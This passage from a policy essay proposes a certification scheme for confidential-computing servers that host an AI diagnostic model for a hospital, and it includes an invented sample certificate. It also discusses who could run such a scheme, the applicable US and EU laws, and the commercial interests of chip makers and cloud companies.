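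Finally, the standard would need to require the certifier to suspend a certificate as soon as someone demonstrates a working attack of the kind it covers, and to withdraw it if the company can't fix the problem in time. Suspension should apply only to the affected claim. For example, a new way of tapping memory chips would be grounds for suspending a claim that the system resists physical attacks, but not necessarily a claim that it resists administrators who have no physical access to the servers.

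### A sample certificate for the hospital's server

This is what a certifier might issue if the server passed the tests for the administrator claim. The dates and hashes are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One server with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA GPUs, which the developer rents from the cloud company |
| Main claim | While the server is processing a patient's record, the attacker below cannot read the record, the answer or the model's weights |
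| Attacker | A cloud company employee who controls the host's software and management tools but has no physical access to the server |
| Approved versions | Loader measurement 7b2c, processor firmware 12, weights file e41d, and the attached list of GPU firmware and settings |
| Approved machine | Only the processor whose number the inspector read on site |
| Evidence | Fresh attestations from all nine chips, a matching repeat build, a review of the loader, a traced test record, and failed attempts to read planted data with full administrator rights |
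| Evidence about people | The key-release policy, the list of those who can change it, and door records; assurance about AAL-2 |
| Relied on without attestation | Fabric Manager, whose version and settings the inspector checked on site |
| Building claim | Nobody can open the server without the operator detecting it. After any opening or unplanned shutdown, the key service withholds the key until an outside inspector has examined the server. This assumes that the operator does not help the attacker |
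| Valid | December 15, 2026, to June 30, 2027, or until an approved version changes or someone publishes a working attack |
| Status | The hospital's computer must check the certifier's signed list every day |

The certificate does not cover:

- an attacker who opens the server, or an operator who lets one in
- the developer, which writes the loader
- copies of the weights on other machines or in backups
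- how the developer trained the model, and whether its diagnoses are correct
- calculation errors from defective chips
- what someone could learn from the length or timing of an answer
- whether the service stays available
- the hospital's own computers and logins.

The entry for Fabric Manager is the weakest part, because the administrator named as the attacker could change that program after the inspector had left. The claim would then depend on the encryption between the GPUs, so a certifier should have a tester misroute the traffic and try to read it.

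The hospital could address most of the exclusions. For example, it could get a separate test of the model's accuracy and arrange a backup for when the server is down.

### Who could run the scheme

A certification scheme needs an owner to write the rules, certifiers to issue certificates, laboratories to do the tests, and an accreditation body to check that the certifiers and laboratories are competent. International standards already exist for the last three: ISO/IEC 17065 for certifiers of products, 17025 for laboratories and 17011 for accreditation bodies. In the US, a NIST program accredits the laboratories that do FIPS tests. In the EU, each country has a national accreditation body.

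NIST could plausibly run the certification scheme in the US, since it already runs the FIPS scheme with Canada. It also has an AI center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But the center's recent guidance for AI developers is voluntary, and enforcing a certificate would be a different kind of work. The EU's cybersecurity agency could draft a scheme under the same law as EUCC.

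Industry could also run a certification scheme. The big payment card companies set up a council that writes security rules for businesses handling card data and approves the assessors who check compliance. A similar council for confidential computing could move faster than a government, but chip makers and cloud companies would be writing the tests for their own products. It seems better for a government to own the scheme and for private laboratories to do the testing, with hospitals and other customers on the committee that writes the tests. A government-run scheme would still have trouble certifying a claim about that government's own intelligence agencies, so a foreign hospital might want a second certificate from its own country.

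Assessors would be harder to find than an owner for the scheme. A laboratory would need people who can attach equipment to a running memory module, others who can audit a key service, and others who can tell whether an administrator could enter a room. University groups developed many of the recent attacks on TEEs, so commercial laboratories might have to hire from them.

Companies would normally pay for their own tests, which gives laboratories a reason to be lenient. The scheme's owner could assign laboratories at random and use a common fund to retest a sample of certified servers. The accreditation body should also send servers with hidden faults to the laboratories and check which faults they find.

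### What the law requires

None of the main laws that would apply to the hospital requires confidential computing by name. In the US, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals and their contractors to assess risks to electronic patient records and protect those records with reasonable measures. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. As protected servers become cheaper and more common, a European regulator could reasonably ask why a hospital had not used one.

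EU banks have a more specific duty. Detailed rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act require them to encrypt data in use where necessary. If they can't, they must process it in a separate, protected environment or take equivalent measures.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including protection against people who tamper with training data or try to extract confidential information. An AI model that suggests diagnoses will usually count as high-risk because medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. This duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices. It was originally due to start in August 2027, but the European Commission has proposed a later date. Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

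Article 42 gives companies a reason to want a certificate. If a high-risk system has one from a recognized EU cybersecurity scheme, regulators will presume that the system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. A certificate based on the sample above would support that presumption for protection against theft of the weights, but not against tampering with training data, which the sample excludes.

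Several US states regulate the largest developers. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. SB 315, an Illinois law signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The company behind the hospital's diagnostic model is probably too small for either law to apply. Auditors under the Illinois law will need evidence about security, and a certification scheme could supply tests that they would otherwise have to invent. The audit itself wouldn't certify a particular server.

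### The industry's case for hardware-backed rules

The Confidential Computing Consortium argues that protection for data in use has to start in hardware. The argument is sound when the threat is a dishonest cloud administrator. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend confidential computing, as did RAND's experts.

The Consortium's members also stand to profit from such rules. They include Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft, which sell protected chips or rent out machines that use them. A survey of more than 600 IT leaders, commissioned by the Consortium from the research firm IDC and published in December 2025, found that 18% of their organizations already used confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it. Pilots can be very small, so the 18% figure is a better guide to how many companies depend on the technology, though it doesn't show that the protection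 works. The most useful result may be that 84% named checking attestations as a barrier, since a certifier could partly take over that task.

Public agencies that don't sell the technology are more cautious. ANSSI says that confidential computing can't secure a whole system on its own. ANSSI also says it can't meet the requirements for protection from non-European laws in section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French scheme for trusted cloud services. An American cloud company therefore couldn't meet those requirements just by moving a French hospital's records into a TEE. ANSSI advises customers to use the technology only when the expected benefits outweigh the development costs.

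The computing overhead is usually small, but engineering and certification would be a larger expense, especially hard on small developers. Smart card makers already reduce this problem with composite evaluation, in which a laboratory certifies the chip once and later evaluations build on the result. For AI servers, the chip makers could pay to certify the processor and GPUs, the cloud company could pay for the server and building, and the hospital's developer would pay only for its loader and key service.

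A hardware rule could also tie customers to one supplier. In the NIST example, Intel makes the processor, runs the verifier and supplies the key broker, and one of the three authors works for Intel. NIST says other products could do the same job. But if a regulator copied the example into a rule, a developer that wanted to switch to AMD would have to replace much more than the processor.

If a rule only required companies to use a TEE, current Intel and AMD processors would comply despite their known weakness to physical attacks, and the Consortium's members would be guaranteed sales. A rule that data must stay unreadable even to someone who opens the server would fail those processors and give their makers a reason to fix the weakness. To prevent lock-in, a certifier could require the key service to accept evidence from at least two chip makers, and test this by moving the hospital's loader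 from an Intel server to an AMD one.
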